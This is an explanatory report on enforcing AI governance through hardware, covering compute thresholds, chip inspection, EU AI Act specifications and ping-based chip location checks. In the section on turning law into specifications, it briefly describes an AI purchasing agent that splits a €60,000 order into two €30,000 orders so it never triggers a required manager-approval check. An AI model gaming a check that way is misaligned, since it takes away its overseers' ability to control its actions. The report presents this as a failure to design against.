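# Enforcing AI Governance Requirements Through Hardware Controls and Formal Verification

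## Who is checked, what is checked, and the hardware involved

Hardware-based AI governance uses computer chips and the equipment around them to check or enforce rules on how people build and run artificial intelligence (AI). In the standard case, one state promises another not to train any AI model with more than a set amount of computation. The second state has little reason to trust the first and wants to know whether it is keeping the promise.

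*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban every training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), and approve and monitor every run between 10²² and 10²⁴. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at everything, and its ceiling is deliberately low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶.

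No government has adopted the draft, but it illustrates the main difficulty. A finished model is a file of numbers that doesn't record how many operations were used to train it, so the other state has to get that number from the machines that trained it.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers set the weights through training. They feed the network large amounts of text, images or other data, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and a training run adjusts them repeatedly, which is why it takes so many operations.

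Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task or changes how it behaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. Inference is running a trained model, with its weights fixed, to compute an answer to a user's question. The draft treaty lets people run existing models but sets a separate, lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP on training them further.

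All three activities use the same chips, so an inspector learns very little from seeing that a data center's machines are busy. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

### Accelerators, memory and links

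The chips in question are accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Their speed is measured in FLOP per second, and training computation in total FLOP. An Nvidia H100, which the draft treaty uses as its unit of computing capacity, performs 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Dividing the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP by that speed gives the total chip time needed to reach it, which can be split among more chips to finish sooner.

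| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |

Real runs are slower. Scher and colleagues assume half of full speed when they estimate costs, which would double every figure. Their draft also bars anyone from keeping a linked group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. They set the limit there because a group of 16 H100s would take years to break the rule, as the first row shows.

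Speed also depends on how many bits each number has. The A100, the H100's predecessor, can perform 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers in its ordinary cores and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers in its specialised matrix units (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). The second figure is 32 times the first, so a rule that counts "operations" has to specify which kind.

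Each accelerator has its own fast memory, 80 gigabytes on an H100. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 25 such chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how developers split the weights into shards and place one on each chip, and how the chips update their shards after every step of training. The chips constantly exchange results, so large-scale training needs very fast links between them. Inference can use much slower links. Chips linked to work together form a cluster, and a data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters. An ordinary processor, the host, sits beside the accelerators and manages their work.

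All of this leaves physical traces that an outsider could in principle look for: power draw, traffic on the links, and the contents of memory. The links are becoming a less dependable sign. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

Chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms because a chip is in one place and has to be manufactured, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that a handful of companies dominate the supply chain, and that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules on these chips would therefore leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

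### Firmware, signatures and hashes

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. It is an obvious place to put a governance function, such as a log of what the chip has done, but someone trying to cheat would also think to replace the firmware.

Digital signatures guard against replacement. The signer holds a private key, a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. A chip with secure boot starts only firmware that carries a valid signature from an approved party, normally the chip's maker. The key and circuitry used for this first check are called the chip's root of trust because all its later security claims depend on them. One such claim is attestation, a signed report identifying the chip and the software it has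 loaded.

A signature shows who approved the firmware but doesn't guarantee that the firmware is sound. Shavit raises the possibility that a chipmaker and the chip's owner collude on a version with a hidden way to turn off the logging.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives it too. Nobody can work out the data from the hash either, provided the data are too varied to guess. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a model's weights today, keep the weights secret, and produce them later if challenged, because substituted weights would not match the hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using hashes to check a whole data centre. The inspecting side would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out, so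 that the operator could later show that its account of the work fits the traffic.

### Prover, verifier and declaration

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from computer security. The prover operates the hardware or model and must show that it complies. The verifier checks the prover's claims. Under a treaty, the prover is a state and the verifier is another state or an international body. Under domestic law, the prover is a company and the verifier is a regulator. A declaration is the prover's statement of what work its hardware ran.

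In the setting that Kimpson and colleagues study, the prover has more control than the verifier. The prover chooses the workload, number formats and clock speeds, while the verifier has a power meter it trusts. A full declaration would contain the prover's most valuable secrets, including its weights and training code, so much of the field's effort goes into checking declarations without reading them.

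Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the verifier's job into four questions:

- Did the declared work take place as declared?
- Does the declared work comply with the rule?
- Did the declared clusters also do something else?
- Are there clusters that nobody declared?

A prover who wants to cheat will exploit whichever of the four questions the verifier is worst at answering, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it on that question.

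For a ceiling as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, the weakest part of enforcement may well be finding hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI, which used public sources and looked only for large sites, had located the facilities that house 15% of them, though it could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. By the table above, a site just under that size could reach the ceiling in little more than a day. Security features on known chips cannot make up for a failure to find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the ceiling is lowered.

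Ansari classifies the mechanisms by three functions. Monitoring shows how someone is using chips, for example through a meter on a data centre's power supply. Verification confirms that a particular claim is true, as when the verifier reruns a sample of the declared work and compares the results. Enforcement constrains or penalises a prover who breaks the rule. An example is an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs to keep working at full speed.

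Nuclear non-proliferation splits verification and enforcement between institutions. As Baker and colleagues note, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. A chip that stops working when its licence lapses combines the two functions in one device and gives whoever issues the licences power over the owner's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of that power.

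### Three tiers of adversary

How strong a mechanism has to be depends on who is trying to defeat it. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a prover who will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. A prover who breaks the rule openly has to be handled through sanctions and diplomacy. Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers.

A commercial firm trying to escape licensing costs or reporting duties will mostly work in software, by modifying poorly protected firmware or disguising its workloads. Signed firmware and secure boot can in principle deal with much of this, and high-end accelerators already have both in some form.

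A well-resourced non-state group, operating from a country that tolerates it, can also attack the chip physically. Some equipment for extracting a secret key or disrupting a licence check is commercially available. Protection exists, but it requires chip area, power and design effort, and Ansari thinks some published designs do not account for this overhead.

A state can keep the chips in its own buildings indefinitely and has laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits. According to Shavit, hardware security specialists commonly believe that unlimited physical access defeats signed firmware and attestation.

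The standard therefore changes with the tier. Against firms and non-state groups, cheating has to cost more than complying. Against a state, Ansari argues for tamper evidence on the IAEA's model, so that an attack on the chip leaves marks an inspector can find. Operation counters that owners can access through firmware may be enough for a regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but would be of little use to a rival government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, stress that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for mechanisms that do not exist yet.

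Ansari also argues that even a state could not plausibly open and edit thousands of chips one by one, and considers a flaw planted during design or manufacturing the graver danger. How reassuring this is depends on the ceiling on training compute, because a lower ceiling can be exceeded with fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 21,000 H100s running at full speed for that long, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs a hundred H100s for four months. Altering a hundred chips by hand looks manageable for a national laboratory.

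### Two meanings of verification

The discussion so far has concerned compliance verification, which means gathering evidence that a prover keeps a rule. For example, an inspector might pick a chip at random, compare its serial number with the register and look for signs of tampering. This gives the inspector a degree of confidence that the prover is complying, which could change after checking another chip.

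Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design, program or model satisfies a specification, which is a statement precise enough for a test, monitor or proof to decide whether it holds. For example, an engineer might prove that a chip's start-up code never runs firmware that fails its signature check. The proof covers every possible firmware file, including files nobody has thought to test, and a program called a proof checker can confirm each step.

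The engineer's proof and the inspector's check cover different things, so neither can replace the other. The proof applies to the code the engineer analysed and assumes that the circuits behave as described. It doesn't show that the chip in a given rack runs that code. The inspector has looked at the actual chip, but its properly signed firmware may still contain a mistake that disables the log.

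### How the field developed

Shavit's 2023 paper set out the first detailed plan for monitoring training through chips, and much later work builds on it. Firmware on each accelerator would save a snapshot of the weights in its memory at random moments and record the snapshot's hash. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including data, settings and intermediate weights, and would have to show that the training it describes produces the recorded snapshots. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

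Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. Shavit calculated that, with ten million chips worldwide, a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days would require roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of accelerators already sold might lack the necessary security features, and that there was no straightforward way to tell a training run from, say, a climate simulation.

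In 2024 researchers turned to the chips themselves. Reports from the Center for a New American Security (*Secure, Governable Chips*) and RAND examined which security features accelerators already had and what governments could do with them. Specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy met at a workshop that August, which led to the 2025 report by O'Gara and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 study considered the harder case of a state trying to cheat.

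Baker and colleagues followed in July 2025 with six largely independent layers of verification. One uses features inside the chip, two use devices attached to it, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They judged that the technical layers would likely remain open to circumvention until research had made substantial progress. Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms in April 2026 similarly found that the ones a treaty needs most were among the least mature. By then researchers had begun to quantify the weaknesses, and in the autumn Kimpson and colleagues measured on real A100s how much computation a prover could hide from a power meter.

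## From a legal requirement to a testable specification

Before a meter or an inspector can test whether a legal requirement is met, someone has to decide what the legal text demands in a particular case and write that down precisely enough to test. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) starts with an article of law, identifies the obligation it creates, turns that obligation into a constraint, and then turns the constraint into an executable check. The name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints, the four things a designer has to specify. The framework is meant for AI agents, programs in which a language model acts through software tools, but the same steps work for limits on chips and training runs.

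### The four steps

Besanson's fullest example concerns a company whose agent places purchase orders.

1. The article is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use.
2. The obligation is the company's reading of that article for its own case. With its lawyers, the company decides that a manager must approve any order of €50,000 or more, and has 600 seconds to do so.
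3. The constraint is a record that engineers write from this reading. It names the legal source, a condition that is true or false of every action (the agent is creating a purchase order, and the amount is at least €50,000), the point at which the software tests the condition, and the response. It also states whether the rule is hard, soft (the agent may break it at a stated cost) or, as here, one that hands the decision to a person.
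4. The check is code that tests the condition before each order goes out. If the condition holds, the code stops the order and asks a manager. If no manager answers in time, it refuses the order.

Turning the article into an obligation requires legal interpretation, and legal scholars disagree about how to do it. The remaining steps are engineering. Article 14 specifies neither the €50,000 nor the 600 seconds. If the company had chosen €500,000 instead, its logs would record no more violations, but a regulator might still find that it had broken the law.

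The engineering can go wrong too. An agent that splits a €60,000 purchase into two €30,000 orders never triggers the check, although the condition works as written. Besanson tested the framework on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. The agent never broke a hard rule when the conditions were exact, but violations rose as Besanson introduced more errors into the conditions or the enforcement software. The simulation could not test whether the company had read the law correctly.

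Laws also change after engineers have written the code. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, for example. Besanson therefore recommends giving every condition and threshold an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a history of changes.

### What a verifier has to establish

An agent's own software can test every purchase order before it goes out. A verifier checking a rival state's data centres has no such access, and has to establish several facts before the rule itself comes into play. The four questions that Baker and colleagues put to a verifier correspond to four subgoals, each of which a prover can defeat in its own way:

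- 1A: declarations are accurate. A prover defeats this by declaring 8×10²⁴ FLOP for a run that took 2×10²⁵.
- 1B: the declared work is compliant. A prover can be honest and still fail, for instance by openly declaring a deployment that lacks a required approval and hoping that nobody notices.
- 2A: no work on known hardware is undeclared. A prover defeats this by secretly training a model on a cluster that it also uses for declared work.
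- 2B: no hardware is undeclared. A prover defeats this with a hidden data centre.

If all four subgoals hold, every large use of AI chips complies with the rule, unless a prover splits secret training between a known cluster and a hidden one. If it does 6×10²⁴ FLOP on each, both amounts are below a limit of 10²⁵, but the total is above it. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall limit.

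Not every rule needs all four. A rule that a company must serve its customers a particular model depends mostly on 1A, and checking it doesn't require a search for hidden data centres.

### Three rules as specifications

A usable specification states what quantity to measure, what evidence will show it, how much error to tolerate and what happens on failure. The table does this for three rules. The first row follows EU law, except that the law does not require the second estimate. The other two rows are illustrations with invented figures.

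| Rule | Quantity | Evidence | Tolerated error | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator of any model above 10²⁵ FLOP | FLOP that count towards training | Chip records, and a second estimate from the model's size and data | 30% of the reported figure | Request for information, then a fine |
| Keep a chip out of a country | The chip's location, once a week | Signed replies from the chip to servers in known places | The margin of the location estimate, and one missed reply | Questions to the owner, inspection, a halt to further sales |
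| Deploy only the evaluated model | Whether the hash of the loaded weights matches | Attestation from randomly chosen servers | No mismatch at all, but a 5% chance of missing a swap on 1% of servers | Withdrawal until someone has evaluated the new model |

### The training threshold

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities", and therefore as posing systemic risk, unless its provider (the company that puts it on the market) successfully contests this. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that developers reserve their chips in advance,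 so they can usually tell before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the threshold as in force in September, two months after the Act was amended.

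In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

Unlike the ceiling in the draft treaty described earlier, the EU threshold is legal to cross. A provider that crosses it breaks the law if it fails to notify the Commission or neglects the duties that follow.

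The Commission accepts two ways of estimating training computation. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips reach. Ten thousand H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, perform 4×10¹⁸ FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. They reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, which is about 29 days or 6.9 million chip-hours. Reaching the revoked US threshold would take the same cluster about 289 days.

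Chip-hours are the easiest part to check because cloud companies already record them for billing. Utilisation is harder to check. At 100% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.8 million chip-hours. A verifier who can count chip-hours but does not trust the prover's utilisation figure would have to investigate every run above that number of chip-hours, including runs at 40% utilisation that had reached only 4×10²⁴ FLOP. The 2.8 million figure also assumes 16-bit arithmetic. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, can reach the threshold in fewer chip-hours.

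The second method estimates C from the size of the model and its training data. For many language models, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of six is there because training takes, for each weight and token, about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists agreement between the two methods as one possible way to verify a declaration.

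Both methods need a decision on which operations count. The Commission's general rule is that all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities counts, and its guidelines settle many particular cases:

- If a developer generates private synthetic data, all of that work counts, even for discarded samples. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100.
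- If a developer merges existing models, the training of each one counts.
- Evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training, do not count.
- Recomputation does not count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later.

These distinctions make sense for a regulator, but a counter on a chip registers an operation in the same way whether it belongs to a training run, an evaluation or a failed experiment. Recomputation alone can raise the chips' work from 6PD to 8PD, a third more than the legal figure, if the whole prediction step is repeated. The hardware can therefore give an upper bound on training compute, but the verifier needs an accurate declaration of what each job was for (subgoal 1A) to calculate the legal quantity.

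The Commission tolerates an error of 30% of the reported estimate, so a provider who reports 8×10²⁴ in good faith may have used 1.04×10²⁵, which is over the threshold. To catch every such case, a regulator would have to examine every report above about 7.7×10²⁴. This is a minor inconvenience for a notification duty, but a treaty that banned runs above the threshold would need a rule for reports within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous findings, from requests for clarification through more intrusive checks to a temporary pause of the cluster.

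So far the evidence consists of what companies report. Ansari found in April 2026 that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

### A chip kept out of a country

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that meet certain performance thresholds. According to Ansari, the controls rest on the assumption that authorities can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect when it is rerouted through a third country, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power elsewhere. The controls provide no way to do any of this.

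The legal question is what "kept out" means. If it refers to the chip's physical position, the specification can use location measurements, which use the travel time of signed messages to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. A company inside the restricted country could still rent the chip over the internet, and the chip would pass every test. If the law's purpose is to deny the country computing power, the specification also has to cover customers, and the evidence has to include rental records.

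The tolerated error rate needs as much thought. If a verifier tracks 100,000 chips and ordinary faults make 0.1% of the honest ones miss their weekly reply, it will get about 100 false alarms a week. Acting only after two missed replies in a row cuts this to about five a year if the faults are independent, but gives a smuggler an extra week. Faults would not be independent if a network failure cut off a whole data centre, so the specification needs a separate procedure for that case.

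### A deployed model identical to the evaluated one

A hash seems to be enough to check compliance with this rule. The evaluator records the hash of the weights it tested, and each server attests to the hash of the weights it has loaded. If 1% of servers run other weights, checking 300 servers at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, provided the attestation is sound.

Deciding what "identical" covers is difficult. Providers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. The rounded model behaves much like the original but has a different hash. A provider can also keep the same weights but change the hidden instructions, the safety filters or the tools the model can use. The hash would still match, though the evaluator's results might no longer apply. A careful specification therefore lists every component whose hash must match and every change that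 requires a new evaluation.

EU law applies a much looser test than a hash check when deciding whether a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties. The company does so only if it changes the model significantly. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives the Commission's indicative criterion as a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Most fine-tuned models fall far below this threshold, but all of them would fail a hash check.

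In Baker and colleagues' version, the claim is that the answers users receive come from the claimed model. This is stronger than a claim about loaded weights, because a server could load the evaluated model but send users' questions to another one. A verifier could test the stronger claim by rerunning a sample of questions and comparing the answers. The same model may give slightly different results on different runs, so the tolerated error can no longer be zero unless the operator makes inference exactly repeatable.

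### What the training threshold misses

A specification can be precise and still leave out much of what the law is meant to control. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that let a developer build a more capable model without crossing a training threshold. They wrote before the US order was revoked and before the Commission issued its guidelines, which resolve some of their questions.

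| Technique | Possible saving in training computation | EU rules | Revoked US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Depends on how the developer divides the work | Counts | Unclear |
| Distillation | Up to about 10 times | Training the older model does not count | Unclear |
| Model expansion | 20–76% | Earlier training counts | Unclear |
| More inference | About 100 times | Does not count | Did not count |

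If fine-tuning didn't count, a developer could train a model with 6×10²⁴ FLOP, add another 6×10²⁴ and call the second part fine-tuning. The EU closes this loophole by counting both. Counting every small adjustment would be burdensome, so Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training computation. They derived the figure from published scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to the computation used to train it. According to those laws, about 14.4% more computation lowers the error by 2%, the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from random variation.

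The EU rules may still leave a gap when two companies split the training of a model. If one trains it with 9×10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5×10²⁴, the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. But the second company used less than a third as much compute as the first, so it would not become a provider under the Commission's indicative criterion.

In distillation, a developer trains a new, usually smaller model on the outputs of an older one. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Orca, which learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's computation. The Commission has since decided that the computation used to train the older model does not count toward the new model's total, although the computation used to generate private data with it does. This choice leaves most of the loophole open, but the opposite choice would be hard to enforce because a developer may know little about how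 another company trained the older model.

Model expansion means enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it. The EU counts the compute from the earlier training, but the total can still be lower than for a model trained from scratch. If expansion saves 76% of the compute, a model equivalent to one that took 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 2.4×10²⁴.

The largest gap is inference, because a developer can improve a model's answers without more training by having it reason for longer, or by producing many answers and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than is usually economical can replace about 99% of the training computation. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that training computation can be reduced by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but this requires 100,000 to a million times more inference. They recommend that regulators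 take inference into account, which would require a new measure. A model's total inference depends mainly on how many people use it, so a limit on the total would apply to popular models before capable ones. Computation per answer would better identify capable models, but it would be harder to observe from outside.

Erben and colleagues agree that the link between training computation and capability has weakened. They still consider it the best measure available before a model is released, and would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. That suggests raising the threshold as frontier runs grow, and Ansari reports that they recommend 10²⁶. The loopholes are a reason to lower it, because they let capable models stay below any threshold the law sets. A regulator can resolve this conflict only by deciding whether it aims to monitor the largest developers or to catch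 every model above a given level of capability.

### Tools that derive requirements from the AI Act

Most of the AI Act contains no number like 10²⁵, so someone has to turn its wording into requirements case by case. In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 practitioners about this work. Many organisations had no systematic way to record their obligations, pass on changes in the law to projects, or trace a requirement back to its source. Participants thought language models could help match obligations to requirements, but had strong concerns about full automation. The sample is small and the interviewees were mostly in Germany, so the study is more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

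Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, tested TERE4AI, a tool that does part of this work. It reads a system's documentation, proposes facts about the system, assigns a risk level under the Act and writes requirements that cite the relevant provisions. They ran it on a program that ranks job applicants and on one that analyses medical scans. It produced 250 requirements, and five AI ethics experts rated a random sample of 37 of those based on the provisions for high-risk systems.

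A majority of the experts rated all 37 requirements correct and complete, 35 clear and 36 specific to the system. Almost every score was a 4 or a 5 out of 5. On the standard measure of agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was −0.13 for correctness and −0.12 for completeness. The scores therefore give no evidence that the experts could tell better requirements from weaker ones. The experts were not lawyers, and they did not check whether the tool had missed any provisions.

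The researchers also had a second AI model rate the same sample. It agreed with the majority on all 37 requirements for both correctness and completeness, on 31 of 37 for clarity, and on 30 of the 36 that had a majority for specificity. A judge that approved everything would have agreed with every majority on correctness, completeness and specificity, and on 35 of 37 for clarity. The study therefore gives no reason to let a model replace the human reviewer.

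The clearest disagreement was about the law itself. The tool classed the medical program as high-risk. Three experts agreed, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell. This classification is the interpretive step in Besanson's framework, and every later step depends on it, because even a perfectly written set of requirements for a high-risk system is useless if the system is illegal.

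### Terms that resist formalisation

Some experts in the TERE4AI study complained that subjective wording left unclear how much a company had to do and how to verify it. The Act uses many subjective terms. Article 14 requires people to oversee a system "effectively", and Article 51 refers to "appropriate" technical tools for identifying high-impact capabilities. Appropriateness can't be measured with an instrument, and what is appropriate for a hiring program may not be for a medical one.

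"Systemic risk" is harder still, since it concerns harm that a model might do across a whole society. The law uses compute as a proxy and presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, though the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A machine can help test the presumption, but the final classification remains a human judgement. Ansari cites the criticism that relying on systemic risk makes the law uncertain and leaves private companies to define critical risks themselves.

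Engineers have few common conventions for dealing with such terms. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) informally surveyed agent software, policy languages and published safety documents. They found no shared vocabulary for specifications, no agreed principles for writing them, and no standard way to combine specifications from different teams, though they acknowledge good work on parts of the problem.

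One common way to make a vague requirement testable is to specify a procedure. A verifier cannot test whether an evaluation was "appropriate", but can test whether the provider ran a named set of tests on the model with a given hash before a given date, and whether the score fell below an agreed limit. Baker and colleagues warn that such a rule may still fail to achieve the policy's purpose. A model can pass every named test and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test for, so they recommend reviewing the rules periodically as understanding improves.

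## Verifying where a chip is

Export controls work only if chips stay where their buyers said they would. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips.

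The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, looks for smuggling through trade data, intelligence, tips and checks abroad. Location verification would add evidence from the chips themselves. The leading method, called ping-based or delay-based location verification, measures how long a short network message (a ping) takes to travel to a chip and back.

### How a ping limits distance

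The verifier needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, and a list of the chips' public keys. The matching private keys stay inside the chips. One check has four steps:

1. The landmark generates a new random number, called a challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives, and checks it against the chip's public key.
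4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion is simple:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

A 10-millisecond round trip averages 5 milliseconds each way. In that time light travels 1,500 km in a vacuum and about 1,000 km in ordinary optical fibre, which slows it by a third.

Without the signature, any computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. The challenge also has to be new each time, or the owner could record the chip's signatures in advance and replay them from a nearby computer. That computer could still forward the challenge to a chip in another country, but the landmark would measure the extra time the message takes to get there and back.

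The 1,500 km limit holds whatever the prover does, because no signal travels faster than light. The 1,000 km limit assumes that the reply came through fibre, and a prover could break that assumption with a radio link, since radio waves cross air at almost the full speed of light. A verifier could set a tighter limit by calibrating against normal internet traffic, which takes detours and waits in queues. However, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that a private fibre line avoids most of those delays. A chip on such a line could be much farther away than the calibration suggests.

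Every millisecond the chip spends on the signature also adds 150 km to the light-speed limit on its distance, so it should sign and reply as fast as possible.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out China at either speed. The chip could still be in Malaysia, Indonesia or southern Thailand. That is too imprecise to lead an inspector to a building, but it is enough to show that the chip is not in China, as an export ban would require.

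### Several landmarks, and the effect of delay

More landmarks narrow the area, because the chip has to lie inside every landmark's circle. If two landmarks 1,200 km apart each measure a round trip of 7 milliseconds over fibre, the chip is within 700 km of both, so it must lie in a lens-shaped area 200 km wide and about 720 km long. A third landmark off to one side would shorten that area.

A prover can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than a signal could cover the distance. Added delay makes the circles larger, and the larger area still contains the chip. A chip in Shanghai therefore cannot pass for one in Singapore, although delay can easily make a chip in Singapore look as if it might be in Shanghai. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a fast reply shows that a chip is near the landmark,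 but a slow one does not show that it is far away.

The rule should require the owner to produce a fast enough reply from a permitted region, and treat a missing or slow reply as grounds for inquiry. If it required the verifier to prove that a chip was in China, a smuggler could defeat it by slowing every reply. Honest owners will fail this test if their nearest landmark is too distant or their network is congested, so the verifier needs landmarks close to the main data centres.

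The protection also depends on treating each response time as an upper limit on distance. Some geolocation software instead uses delay to estimate the distance itself, so a prover who slowed some replies more than others could shift the estimated position. IAPS therefore distinguishes locating a chip anywhere without prior information, which still had several unresolved difficulties in 2024, from confirming that a chip is outside a restricted country. The second problem was narrower, and IAPS thought this capability was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

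### What tests on real chips have found

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s. The landmarks were ordinary servers rented on Google Cloud Run, so a regulator might not have to build its own network. The article gives no figure for accuracy.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* does give figures, for two other Nvidia chips that the researchers rented from cloud providers. They located a B200 to within 79 km and a V100 to within 298 km. The results differed because landmarks were dense around the B200 but much sparser around the V100. The researchers identified each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware rather than a key from the chipmaker. They describe the resulting guarantees as weaker, suited to operators who cooperate.

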